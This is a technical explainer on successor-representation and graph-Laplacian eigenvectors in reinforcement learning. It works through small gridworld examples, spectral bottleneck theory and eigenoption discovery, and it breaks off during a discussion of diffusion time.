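# Successor Representation Eigenvectors as Maps of an Environment's Structure

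## What the successor representation and its eigenvectors are

The successor representation (SR) is a matrix of predictions used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards how to act. Each entry is the expected number of visits to one state after starting from another, with later visits counting less. Dayan (1993) introduced the SR in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposing that what an agent learns in one state should carry over to states with similar successors.

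The SR is a square matrix, and each of its eigenvectors assigns one number to every state. Colouring the states by these numbers produces a picture of the environment. In small simulated buildings, the values of the leading eigenvectors distinguish the rooms, change steeply at doorways and peak in far corners, even though the agent started without a floor plan and may never have received a reward.

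### A maze with four cells

An example environment has four square cells in a two-by-two grid, with a wall between the top two. The only path runs from cell 1 at the top left to cell 2 at the bottom left, cell 3 at the bottom right and cell 4 at the top right. Cells 1 and 4 touch, but an agent has to go down, across and up to get from one to the other.

Researchers usually describe such a setting as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (here the cells), a set of actions (up, down, left, right), the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the expected reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In this maze, a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is.

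A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The uniform random policy picks every available action with equal probability. Once the policy is fixed, the agent's movement can be described without reference to actions by the transition matrix P, which lists the probability of going from each state to every state, including itself, in one step. From cell 1, three of the four moves hit a wall, so under the uniform random policy the agent stays with probability 0.75 and reaches cell 2 with probability 0.25. From cell 2, it stays with probability 0.5 and moves to cell 1 or cell 3 with probability 0.25 each. Cell 3 mirrors cell 2, and cell 4 mirrors cell 1.

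Now suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends in cell 4. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives a reward k steps away a weight of γᵏ, so distant rewards count for less. The value of a state under a policy is the expected total discounted reward from that state onwards. With γ = 0.9, cell 3 should have a higher value than cell 1, and the SR gives the exact values.

### From one-step transitions to long-run visits

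P looks one step ahead, and P multiplied by itself looks two steps ahead. From cell 1 the two-step probabilities are 0.625 for cell 1, 0.3125 for cell 2, 0.0625 for cell 3 and zero for cell 4. Adding up all the powers of P, each with its discount, gives the SR, which many papers write as Ψ:

Ψ = I + γP + γ²P² + γ³P³ + … = (I − γP)⁻¹

The identity matrix I at the front counts the visit the agent is making now. The closed form on the right is the matrix version of the geometric series 1 + x + x² + … = 1/(1 − x), and it holds for any γ below 1. For the four-cell maze, with γ = 0.9 and the uniform random policy, it comes to:

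| Start | Visits to cell 1 | Visits to cell 2 | Visits to cell 3 | Visits to cell 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cell 1 | 4.88 | 2.60 | 1.49 | 1.03 |
| Cell 2 | 2.60 | 3.76 | 2.15 | 1.49 |
| Cell 3 | 1.49 | 2.15 | 3.76 | 2.60 |
| Cell 4 | 1.03 | 1.49 | 2.60 | 4.88 |

Every row sums to 1/(1 − γ) = 10, so the discounted visits total ten wherever the agent starts. The walls and the policy determine how those visits are divided among the states.

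Multiplying this table by the rewards gives the value of every state. The value of a state is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next, so v = r + γPv, where r lists the expected reward in each state. Rearranging gives v = (I − γP)⁻¹r = Ψr. With the reward in cell 4, the values of the four cells are the last column of the table, 1.03, 1.49, 2.60 and 4.88. If the reward moves to cell 2, the values become the second column, and the agent has nothing new to learn about the maze. A change to the walls does require new learning, because it alters entries throughout the table.

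The formula needs P, which an agent usually doesn't have. It can still learn Ψ from experience by temporal-difference learning, a method that corrects each prediction using the prediction made one step later. Machado, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation*, write the rule as follows. After a move from state s to state s′, the agent updates its estimate for every state j:

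Ψ(s, j) ← Ψ(s, j) + η[1(s = j) + γΨ(s′, j) − Ψ(s, j)]

Here 1(s = j) equals 1 if j is the state the agent has just left and 0 otherwise, and η is a small step size. Suppose the table starts with all zeros, η = 0.1, and the agent walks from cell 1 to 2, on to 3, and back to 2. The first two moves set the entries for "cell 1 from cell 1" and "cell 2 from cell 2" to 0.1. On the third move the agent updates the row for cell 3. Because the entry for "cell 2 from cell 2" is no longer zero, the entry for "cell 2 from cell 3" rises to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. Predictions spread backwards along the agent's paths, a little at each visit. This update is the standard rule for learning values, with visits in place of rewards.

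All of these numbers depend on the agent's policy. If the agent in the maze stops wandering, heads straight for cell 4 and stays there, the row for cell 1 changes from 4.88, 2.60, 1.49 and 1.03 to 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 7.29, even though the maze is the same. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, show the same effect on a larger grid. One state on the way to the goal has an entry of 0.16 under a random policy and 0.66 under the optimal one, and the entries for states off the shortest path drop to zero. (They start counting at the next state, which adds a factor of P to their formula, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the table above.) This dependence on policy also limits the trick of moving the reward. The new values are correct for the old policy, but the SR has to be updated once the agent changes its behaviour to suit the new reward.

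### Close in space, far apart in time

The table illustrates the point Dayan made with a navigation task. Cells 2 and 4 both share a side with cell 1, but an agent that starts in cell 1 can expect 2.60 discounted visits to cell 2 and only 1.03 to cell 4.

Machado and colleagues draw a larger version, modelled on Dayan's. Three points, A, B and C, lie on a grid with walls. C is nearer to A than B is in a straight line, but a wall separates A from C, so an agent at A can reach B much sooner. An agent given only its (x, y) coordinates would tend to treat A and C as neighbours. In A's row of the SR, plotted on the grid with red for high numbers and blue for low ones, B is closer to A than C is.

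A whole row can also serve as a description of a state, and the distance between two rows then measures how different the two states' futures are. In the four-cell maze, the Euclidean distance is 2.68 between the rows for cells 1 and 2 and 5.67 between the rows for cells 1 and 4. Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman, in *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, used this measure as a stand-in for the distance people perceive. Earlier experiments had found that people overestimate the distance between places on opposite sides of a border. In the paper's simulation, the distance between the rows for two points on either side of a partly open barrier grew without limit as the barrier became harder to cross.

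A table with a row and a column for every state is impractical when the states are, say, all the screens of a video game. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2017) replaces visits to states with features, which are numbers that describe a situation and that many states can share. Successor features are the expected discounted sums of those numbers under a policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the value is the same weighted sum of the successor features, so an agent can again evaluate a known policy on a new reward without relearning what the policy leads to. If each state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, the successor features are the SR. Neural networks can estimate successor features, but someone has to supply the underlying features or find a way to learn them.

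### Eigenvectors as pictures

An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers whose entries all change by the same factor, the eigenvalue, when the matrix multiplies the list. An eigenvector of the SR has one entry per state. If those entries were rewards, the value of each state would be its reward times the eigenvalue.

The SR of the four-cell maze has four eigenvectors, with eigenvalues of about 10, 4.31, 1.82 and 1.15. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue has the same value in every cell, so its heatmap is a single colour. The next assigns 0.65 to cell 1, 0.27 to cell 2, −0.27 to cell 3 and −0.65 to cell 4. On a heatmap, its colour changes gradually along the path, and the reddest and bluest cells, 1 and 4, are side by side with the wall between them. The third eigenvector (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) is positive at the ends of the path and negative in the middle, and the fourth changes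 sign at every step.

These pictures differ from the heatmap for point A in the wall example. The heatmap shows one row of the SR, with numbers that fade away from a starting state, whereas an eigenvector comes from the whole matrix and has no starting state. An eigenvector shows which states have similar numbers and where the numbers change fast. Its sign is arbitrary, since swapping all the reds and blues gives an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, so red never means good, near, or frequently visited.

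The same patterns turn up in a matrix with no discount factor in it. Draw every state as a dot and join two dots if the agent can step between them. Write W for the table of connections and D for the diagonal table that holds the number of connections of each state. The graph Laplacian is L = D − W. Multiply it by a list f of numbers on the states, and each state receives the sum of its differences from its neighbours:

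(Lf)(x) = Σ (f(x) − f(y)), over all neighbours y of x

If f hardly varies between neighbours, the result is close to zero, so Laplacian eigenvectors with small eigenvalues are smooth and those with large ones vary rapidly. In the maze, the second eigenvector of the SR starts 0.65, 0.27. Cell 1 has a single neighbour, so the Laplacian gives it 0.65 − 0.27 = 0.38, which is 0.586 times 0.65. The factor is the same for the other three cells, so this eigenvector is also an eigenvector of the Laplacian. It has the smallest eigenvalue of the non-constant eigenvectors, which makes it the smoothest of them. Graph theorists call it the Fiedler vector. Some papers use a normalised Laplacian that divides out the number of connections, which matters when states have unequal numbers of neighbours.

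### Where the idea came from

The Laplacian entered this field separately from the SR. *Proto-Value Functions* (Mahadevan, 2005) proposed using the smoothest Laplacian eigenvectors, which it called proto-value functions, as building blocks from which an agent could assemble the value function of any task in a given environment. In a three-room gridworld with 1,260 states and a reward at a single goal, a weighted sum of 10 proto-value functions gave a reasonable approximation of the optimal values, and 20 gave a fairly accurate one. The paper presents the method as independent of the policy the agent explores with, since the agent only has to learn which states connect to which.

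In 2014 Stachenfeld and colleagues stated explicitly that, for an agent that walks at random, the SR and the normalised Laplacian have the same eigenvectors up to a scaling. They proposed that grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves, compute something like these eigenvectors. They also suggested that an agent could use the eigenvectors to divide a space into rooms and so find subgoals.

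The field already had a formal language for subgoals. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option as a course of action that may last many steps. It consists of a policy, the states where the agent may start it, and a rule for when it stops. In the paper's example of opening a door, the policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it. The option is available wherever there is a door, and it stops when the door is open. A single action counts as an option that lasts one step. The definition doesn't specify where options come from, and people who tried to find them automatically had mostly looked for bottlenecks, which are states such as doorways that join otherwise poorly connected regions.

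Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017), in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, took the options from eigenvectors instead, using those of the Laplacian. They rewarded the agent for each increase in an eigenvector's value from one state to the next, and called this internal reward an eigenpurpose. The option whose policy maximises it is an eigenoption, which moves the agent to higher values on the heatmap until it can get no higher. Machado, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Eigenoption Discovery through the Deep Successor Representation*, switched to the SR, which handles random transitions and which an agent can learn as it goes. They used a neural network to estimate successor features from the raw pixels of Atari games.

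According to the survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), the SR is now prominent in research on options, largely because it is predictive and easy to learn step by step. Recent systems often skip the SR and train a network to approximate the Laplacian eigenvectors directly. The agent in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) uses this approach and has the best results on ten hard Atari games among agents that learn from a single stream of experience.

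An Atari game differs from the four-cell maze in two ways. In a gridworld, a program can compute every eigenvector exactly, and anyone can compare the picture with the floor plan. An agent that sees only pixels has to estimate the eigenvectors, usually with no right answer to check them against, so how far can anyone trust the pictures? The policy also changes. The match between the SR and the Laplacian assumes that the agent moves at random, and an agent that has learned anything doesn't. Do the eigenvectors of its SR still describe the environment, or do they describe the agent's behaviour in it?

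## Why the eigenvectors mark rooms and doorways

In a building small enough to solve by hand, with an agent that moves at random, nobody has to take a picture on trust, because algebra gives every eigenvector exactly. Suppose the building has two rooms of three states each. States 1, 2 and 3 make up the left room, states 4, 5 and 6 the right room, and the only door joins state 3 to state 4. The agent has three actions in every state. Two of them lead to the other two states of the room. In states 3 and 4 the third action leads through the door, and in the other four states it runs into a wall and leaves the agent in place. The uniform random policy picks each action with probability 1/3, which gives this transition matrix P:

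| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 | To 5 | To 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in state 1 makes, on average, 7.35 of its ten discounted visits to the left room and 2.65 to the right.

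### The discount factor leaves the pictures alone

Let e be an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue μ, so that Pe = μe. Multiplying by P replaces each state's number with the average over the places where the agent may go next. Put 1 on states 1 and 2, 0.56 on state 3, and the negatives of these on the right room, which makes (1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1, −1). From state 1 the average is (1 + 1 + 0.56)/3 = 0.854. From state 3 it is (1 + 1 − 0.56)/3 = 0.48, which is 0.854 times 0.56. The right room mirrors the left, so the list is an eigenvector with μ = 0.854. (Exactly, 0.56 is (√17 − 3)/2 and 0.854 is (1 + √17)/6.)

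Getting from P to the SR takes one line. Applying P k times multiplies e by μᵏ, so

Ψe = (1 + γμ + γ²μ² + …)e = e/(1 − γμ)

The SR therefore has the same eigenvector, with eigenvalue 1/(1 − γμ). As long as γ is above 0 the argument also runs backwards, so the SR has no eigenvectors that P lacks. The two-room building has these:

| Values on states 1 to 6 | Eigenvalue of P | Eigenvalue of the SR (γ = 0.9) | Eigenvalue of I − P |
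| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1, −1) | 0.854 | 4.32 | 0.146 |
| three eigenvectors with equal eigenvalues | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (−0.28, −0.28, 1, −1, 0.28, 0.28) | −0.521 | 0.68 | 1.521 |

A far-sighted agent's map is no coarser than a short-sighted agent's, because changing γ changes the SR's eigenvalues but not its eigenvectors. The second eigenvalue is 1.75 at γ = 0.5 and 6.46 at γ = 0.99, but its eigenvector assigns the same six numbers to the states. The eigenvectors also keep their order, because 1/(1 − γμ) rises with μ. This holds for any P, whatever the policy. Only the next step, which connects the SR to the graph Laplacian, requires the random walk.

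### From the SR to the Laplacian

Let W count, for each pair of states, the actions that lead from one to the other, with a blocked move counting as a connection from a state to itself. Let D hold each state's total, which is 3 everywhere in this building. Under the uniform random policy P = D⁻¹W, so

I − P = D⁻¹(D − W) = D⁻¹L

An eigenvector of P with eigenvalue μ is then an eigenvector of D⁻¹L with eigenvalue 1 − μ, so the SR's largest eigenvalues belong to the same eigenvectors as the Laplacian's smallest.

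In the paper that moved eigenoptions to the SR, Machado and colleagues state the match as a theorem about the symmetric version of the normalised Laplacian, D^(−1/2) L D^(−1/2). If λ_SR is an eigenvalue of the SR and e_SR its eigenvector, the Laplacian has

λ = 1 − (1 − 1/λ_SR)/γ, with eigenvector γ⁻¹D^(1/2) e_SR

Substituting 4.32 and γ = 0.9 gives 0.146, as in the table. The factor γ⁻¹ changes only the eigenvector's length, which has no meaning. The factor D^(1/2) multiplies each state's value by the square root of its number of connections, so it makes no difference when every state has the same number of actions. There is also a practical reason to use the SR's largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors: according to the paper, they are statistically more robust to estimation errors than the smallest.

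The original theorem's only stated condition is a uniform random policy. When Machado and colleagues restated it in 2023, they added that the environment must be symmetric and deterministic, meaning that the agent can reverse every transition and each action has only one possible outcome. The proof requires a slightly weaker condition, that P = D⁻¹W with a symmetric W. It therefore still holds if a door jams equally often from both sides, but generally fails if there are one-way passages or the policy favors some actions.

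In the two-room building, the D^(1/2) factor changes the eigenvector's values but not its sign, which still flips at the door. If a program leaves out the blocked moves when it counts connections, states 3 and 4 have three connections and the other states have two. With the value at the back of the room set to 1, the value next to the door is then 0.56 for D − W, 0.59 for D⁻¹L and 0.72 for the symmetric version. The three heatmaps would look much alike, but the numbers aren't interchangeable, so it matters which matrix a paper used. The name alone may not settle this, because, as von Luxburg (2007) warns in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, every author just calls "his" matrix the graph Laplacian.

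### Flat rooms and steep doors

So far this is bookkeeping. It explains why two matrices share their eigenvectors, but not why the eigenvectors should look like a floor plan. For that the useful fact is an identity that von Luxburg proves in two lines. For any list f of numbers on the states,

fᵀLf = Σ (f(x) − f(y))², over all connected pairs x, y

The left side summarizes the Laplacian's effect on f as a single number. The right side is the total squared difference across connections, so it measures how rough f is. The smoothest lists are constant. To rule them out, we require the values to sum to zero and their squares to have a fixed sum. Among the lists that meet both requirements, the second eigenvector of L has the lowest roughness, and its eigenvalue is that roughness divided by the sum of squares.

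Here are four candidates for the two-room building:

| Values on states 1 to 6 | Squared differences | Squared length | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1) | 4 | 6 | 0.667 |
| (1, 1, 0.33, −0.33, −1, −1) | 2.22 | 4.22 | 0.526 |
| (1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1, −1) | 2.03 | 4.63 | 0.438 |

The first puts the contrast inside a room, where every state has two neighbours, so the values differ across three connections. The second puts all of the contrast at the door, so the values differ across only one connection, but that jump of 2 adds 4 to the total when squared. The third spreads the change evenly, so that every nonzero step is the same size, but the steps inside the rooms then add too much. The eigenvector is the compromise, with a step of 1.12 at the door and steps of 0.44 between state 3 and the back of the room.

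The size of the jump also follows from a sum over one room. In an eigenvector, the differences between a state's value and its neighbours' values add up to the eigenvalue λ times the state's own value. When these equations are added up over the left room, each difference between two states in the room appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. Only the difference across the door remains, so it must equal λ times the sum of the room's values, or 0.438 × 2.56 = 1.12. Similarly, the differences across any line that divides the building in two add up to λ times the sum of the values on one side. This total is divided among the connections that cross the line, so the value changes steeply at a doorway, where there is only one connection.

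If the door is closed, the Laplacian has the eigenvalue 0 twice, and its eigenvectors are flat in each room. Von Luxburg treats an open door as a small disturbance of this case. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far a change in a matrix can turn its eigenvectors. Here, the sine of the angle between the flat pattern and the real one is at most the size of the change divided by the gap to the nearest unrelated eigenvalue. For the two rooms this bound is 0.78 and the actual sine is 0.24, so the bound holds but is loose. If the door opened on only one try in ten, the flat pattern would be disturbed much less, and the eigenvector would be (1, 1, 0.94, −0.94, −1, −1).

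The eigenvectors also describe how quickly a random walk loses information about where it started. With each step, the part of the agent's probability distribution that lies along an eigenvector shrinks by the factor μ. In this building, the patterns with μ = 0 vanish after one step, so the distribution no longer depends on exactly where in the back of a room the agent started. The room-against-room pattern shrinks by only 15% a step, and an agent that started in state 1 is still in the left room after five steps with probability 0.75. The leading eigenvectors capture the information about the starting point that lasts longest, which in a building with narrow doors is the room the agent started in.

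### Why the peaks are usually far corners

In the two-room building, the extreme values, 1 and −1, belong to the four states that aren't next to the door. Machado and colleagues show the same pattern in the four-room gridworld, where the first two non-constant eigenvectors have their largest differences between diagonally opposite corners. The eigenvector equation guarantees part of this pattern. If a state has a positive value, the average of its neighbours must be lower, so at least one neighbour must be lower. From any positive state, you can therefore keep moving to a lower-valued neighbour until you reach the sign change.

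The two peaks need not be the two states farthest apart. Researchers had conjectured that they always are in trees, which are networks without loops, like a maze with a single route between any two places. *The Fiedler Rose* (Evans, 2011) disproved this with a tree shaped like a flower. The two ends farthest from each other are the tip of the stem and the tip of a leaf, but the extreme values fall on the stem and on a cluster of short petals.

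Evans explains this using heat. If one part of the network starts hot and another cold, the smoothest non-constant eigenvector describes the temperature difference that lasts longest, and its extremes are the best-insulated points. Many petals together trap heat, or a wandering agent, better than one slightly longer leaf does. In a building, a hall lined with alcoves can have a more extreme eigenvector value than the more distant end of a bare corridor.

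*Schur reduction of trees and extremal entries of the Fiedler vector* (2018) proves that a tree's Fiedler vector always takes its extreme values at dead ends, and gives conditions under which these are the ends of the longest path. *Extreme Values of the Fiedler Vector on Trees* (2019) finds no reason to expect the extremes at the ends of the longest path for trees in general. Extra branches in the middle, or a state with very many neighbours, can move them elsewhere. Most gridworlds contain loops, so these theorems don't cover them, but their peaks are also places that a random walk is slow to reach and leave. In a plain rectangular room, such a place is a far corner.

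### What Cheeger's inequality guarantees

The two-room building was designed to have one obvious door, but a general result ties the second eigenvalue to the narrowest bottleneck in an arbitrary environment. Chung, in *Laplacians of graphs and Cheeger inequalities*, measures a bottleneck by splitting the states into two groups and dividing the number of connections between them by the volume of the smaller group, where volume is the total number of connections that a group's states have. The lowest ratio over all possible splits is the Cheeger constant h.

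The best split of the two-room building is at the door. One connection crosses it and each room has volume 9, so h = 1/9. This is also the chance that an agent equally likely to be anywhere in the left room leaves it on the next step. Because h divides by volume, it depends on the size of the rooms as well as the width of the door. In a gridworld with four actions, a two-state closet behind a door one state wide has a ratio of 1/8, while an opening five states wide between two halls of a hundred states each has a ratio of 1/80, which makes it the tighter bottleneck by this measure.

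Cheeger's inequality says that the second-smallest eigenvalue λ₂ of the normalised Laplacian satisfies

h²/2 ≤ λ₂ ≤ 2h

For the two rooms, the inequality is 0.006 ≤ 0.146 ≤ 0.222. Chung proves the upper bound using a list that is constant on each side of the best split. Here that is the list (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1) from the table above, whose ratio of 0.667 becomes 0.222 after dividing by the three connections per state. The true eigenvector is at least as smooth as this list, so its eigenvalue can't exceed 0.222. The factor of 2 in the upper bound is necessary. *Impact of Connectivity on Laplacian Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Giorgi, Olivieri and colleagues, 2026) gives the bound as h, but that fails for the two rooms, because 0.146 is more than 1/9 (about 0.111).

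A tight bottleneck makes λ₂ small, and a small λ₂ means that a fairly tight bottleneck exists somewhere. Giorgi and colleagues observed the first effect in 15-by-15 gridworlds, where λ₂ fell as they added up to 50 walls at random without ever cutting the grid in two.

The inequality bounds the lowest ratio but doesn't locate the door. *Four proofs for the Cheeger inequality and graph partition algorithms* (Chung, 2007) gives a stronger version that uses the eigenvector to find a split with a low ratio. The method sorts the states by their value in the eigenvector and considers only the splits that put the highest i states on one side. The best of these has a ratio of at most √(2λ₂), and so at most 2√h. In the two-room building, this means checking 5 splits instead of all 31. Their ratios are 0.67, 0.33, 0.11, 0.33 and 0.67, and the lowest belongs to the split at the door.

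The guarantee covers the best threshold, which need not be zero. Von Luxburg describes an example by Guattery and Miller, known as the cockroach graph, where the choice of threshold matters a great deal. The graph is like two long parallel corridors, joined by side doors at every step along their right half only. Cutting across both corridors in the middle severs 2 connections and leaves two equal halves. But the second eigenvector has opposite signs in the two corridors, so splitting it at zero cuts every side door.

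Suppose each half-corridor is ten states long. The eigenvector's value is 1 at the left end of one corridor and −1 at the left end of the other, and its magnitude falls to about 0.05 at the first side door and 0.01 at the second. This describes the random walk correctly, because the two left ends take longest to mix. But treating the sign change as the bottleneck picks out ten side doors with almost no difference in value across them. A threshold of 0.1 works much better, separating one left-hand corridor from everything else by cutting only one connection.

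A small λ₂ can also occur without a doorway in the everyday sense. A straight corridor of 20 states, in which the agent can only go left or right, has λ₂ = 0.012, far below the 0.146 of the two rooms. Its eigenvector changes sign exactly in the middle, even though there is no doorway there. The corridor is equally narrow everywhere, and a cut in the middle splits the states most evenly.

### Arbitrary signs and arbitrary mixtures

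The eigenvectors discussed so far are exact, but some of their features come from the software rather than the building. The simplest is the sign of each eigenvector. *Laplacian Canonization* (2023) puts the number of valid sign choices for k eigenvectors at 2ᵏ, so a set of ten heatmaps can be coloured in 1,024 equally correct ways.

Equal eigenvalues cause more trouble. The SR of the two-room building has the eigenvalue 1 three times. One set of eigenvectors for it is

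- (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which contrasts the two back states of the left room
- (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, −1), which does the same in the right room
- (1, 1, −2, −2, 1, 1), which contrasts the states at the door with the rest

The SR multiplies each of these three eigenvectors by 1, so it also multiplies any weighted sum of them by 1. For example, adding the first and the third gives (2, 0, −2, −2, 1, 1), which is an equally valid eigenvector. A heatmap of it would single out state 1, even though states 1 and 2 are identical in every respect. Only the space spanned by all three eigenvectors is a property of the building, because the particular eigenvectors chosen within it depend on the program that computed them.

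*Sign and Basis Invariant Networks for Spectral Graph Representation Learning* (2022) compares numpy and scipy, two standard Python libraries, at their default settings. Given the same symmetric matrix, they tend to return eigenvectors that differ in sign or, when several eigenvectors share an eigenvalue, in how those eigenvectors are mixed. Each library gives consistent results from call to call, so a researcher who uses only one would never notice the difference.

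Symmetry is the usual cause of equal eigenvalues, and test environments tend to be symmetrical. *Minimal Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Abelian Groups* (2026) uses another six-state network as its example, with two groups of three states and each state connected to all three in the opposite group. Its Laplacian has the eigenvalue 3 four times, so four of its six eigenvectors can be replaced by any other basis of the space they span.

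Even the leading eigenvectors can be ambiguous when their eigenvalues tie. In an empty square room of 10 by 10 states with the four usual moves, two eigenvectors share the second-largest eigenvalue. One varies from left to right and the other from top to bottom, and a program may return either of them or a combination, such as a gradient along a diagonal. Adding one column breaks the tie. With γ = 0.9, the SR's eigenvalues are then 8.46 for the left-to-right eigenvector and 8.20 for the top-to-bottom one, so the second eigenvector must vary along the longer side.

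The eigenvector behind that picture is unique in theory, but a small error in the SR could still rotate it, because the Davis–Kahan bound has the gap between eigenvalues in its denominator. Giorgi and colleagues prove a similar bound for eigenvectors that an agent learns from experience. This bound grows without limit as the gap closes between the eigenvalues of the last eigenvector the agent keeps and the first it discards. The discount factor matters because it changes the size of the gap. In the two-room building, the gap between the SR's second and third eigenvalues is 3.32 at γ = 0.9 and 0.75 at γ = 0.5, so an error of a given size can rotate the eigenvector more at the lower discount factor.

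### Rules for reading a picture

For an exact eigenvector of a random walk with symmetric connections, the mathematics supports the following rules.

- Before comparing two pictures, reverse the colours of one of them if that makes them agree better.
- To find a door, look for a step that is large compared with the steps around it. In the two-room building the step at the door is 1.12 against 0.44 next to it. The place where the colour changes from red to blue may be a door, the middle of a corridor or a row of side doors.
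- Read a peak as a place where a random walk gets stuck, and check the map before calling it the farthest corner.
- Don't take equal colours for closeness. States 1 and 2 have the same value, yet a random walk needs 12 steps on average to get from one to the other and back. From state 1 to state 6 and back it needs 42. Von Luxburg gives a formula that splits such round-trip times among the eigenvectors of L, with a weight of 1/λ for each. The second eigenvector accounts for about 35 of the 42 steps and for none of the 12.
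- With more than two rooms, use several eigenvectors together. In von Luxburg's example of 200 data points in four clusters, the sign of the second eigenvector separates clusters 1 and 2 from 3 and 4, the third separates 1 and 4 from 2 and 3, and the fourth separates 1 and 3 from 2 and 4. No single picture shows all four clusters, but the three together do.
- Print the eigenvalues next to the pictures. A sharp drop, like the one from 4.32 to 1 in the two-room building, suggests how many eigenvectors describe rooms (here two, counting the constant one). Where neighbouring eigenvalues are equal or nearly so, treat their eigenvectors as a group, and don't interpret the shape of any one of them.

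## Gridworld experiments with eigenvectors and eigenoptions

An eigenoption rewards an agent for moving to states where an eigenvector has higher values. Most tests of eigenoptions use small gridworlds, which let researchers see where each option stops and measure how much faster the agent gets around.

### From an eigenvector to an option

In the four-cell maze, the smoothest non-constant eigenvector e has the values 0.65, 0.27, −0.27 and −0.65 along the path from cell 1 to cell 4. In their 2017 paper, Machado and colleagues define the eigenpurpose as the reward

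r(s, s′) = e(s′) − e(s)

for a move from state s to state s′. Going from cell 4 to cell 3 earns 0.38, the next step to cell 2 earns 0.54, and the last step to cell 1 earns 0.38. Steps in the other direction cost the same amounts, and bumping into a wall earns nothing. The environment's own reward plays no part.

The agent then learns a policy that maximises the discounted sum of these rewards. Any standard method works, and the problem is easy because nearly every move gives a positive or negative reward. With γ = 0.9, the highest possible totals are 1.18 from cell 4, 0.89 from cell 3 and 0.38 from cell 2, each achieved by moving straight to cell 1.

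The paper gives the agent an extra action, "terminate", with a value of 0, to determine when the option stops. The option ends in any state where no ordinary action has a value above 0, and the agent may start it in any other state. In cell 1, stepping down and coming back would give −0.38 + 0.9 × 0.38 = −0.04, so the option ends there.

Every eigenoption stops somewhere if the environment is finite and γ is below 1. Because the rewards are differences between the eigenvector's values in successive states, their discounted sum from a state s equals a weighted average of the values in the states that follow, minus e(s). This sum can't be positive from the state with the highest value, so the option stops there if it hasn't already.

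An option can also stop at a lower peak. The maze's third eigenvector (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) has a peak at each end of the path. Walking from one end to the other gives a reward of −1 at the first step and 1 at the third, which discounting reduces to 0.81. The agent therefore stays at whichever end it reaches first. With a smaller γ, it stops at nearby peaks more readily.

The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so Machado and colleagues use both signs. Flipping the signs in the first example gives a second option, which leads to cell 4. An environment can therefore have up to twice as many eigenoptions as states, and the agent normally adds them in order of smoothness.

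### Corners first, doorways later

The 2017 experiments used an empty 10-by-10 room, an I-shaped maze and a grid of four rooms joined by doorways. The smoothest eigenvectors produced options such as walking down a corridor, going to a corner of the open room, and going to a particular room in the four-room grid. In that grid, the fifth eigenoption was the first to stop at the entrance to a doorway.

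Eigenvectors mark a doorway with a steep slope, but an eigenoption stops at a peak. In the two-room building, the agent earns its largest reward, 1.12, for stepping through the door, but it can earn another 0.44 by continuing to the back of the room, so the option doesn't end at the doorway. Eigenvectors that vary more rapidly have more peaks, and eventually one of these peaks falls on a doorway.

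Methods that use the slopes or signs of similar eigenvectors can find doorways. Stachenfeld and colleagues treated the positive and negative parts of the eigenvectors as separate regions and looked for the bottlenecks between them. Kompella and colleagues developed Continual Curiosity-driven Skill Acquisition, which starts from slowly changing features closely related to Laplacian eigenvectors. It rewards skills that produce large changes in those features, and according to Machado and colleagues, the resulting options seek bottlenecks.

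The exact position of a peak can depend on how blocked moves are counted. In the follow-up paper that based eigenoptions on the SR, Machado and colleagues found that the 2017 options stopped one tile short of the corners. The 2017 connection counts excluded blocked moves, so a corner state had two connections and the state diagonally inside it had four. The D^(1/2) factor in the normalised Laplacian therefore lowered the corner's value relative to the inner state's. The SR counts a blocked move as a visit to the same state, which puts the peak back in the corner.

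The open room has a bigger ambiguity, because software may return any mixture of its two smoothest non-constant eigenvectors. A left-to-right eigenvector is highest along an entire wall, while a diagonal mixture is highest in one corner. When Machado and colleagues returned to this room in 2023, they added pairs of the first four eigenoptions and got options for moving up, down, left and right. This is what should happen if the software had returned two diagonal mixtures, because adding a slope towards the top right to a slope towards the bottom right gives a slope to the right. Going to a corner is a sensible option in an empty room, but the mathematics would equally have allowed options that go to a wall.

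### Why a few options make exploration worse

To measure exploration, the 2017 paper introduced diffusion time, the expected number of decisions a random walk needs to get from one randomly chosen state to another. At each decision, the agent picks with equal probability among its ordinary actions and the available options. An option counts as one decision however many steps it takes, and passing through a state in the middle of an option doesn't count as reaching it. In small environments, diffusion time can be calculated exactly by setting one state as the goal, solving for the expected number of decisions to reach it from every other state, and averaging over all goals.

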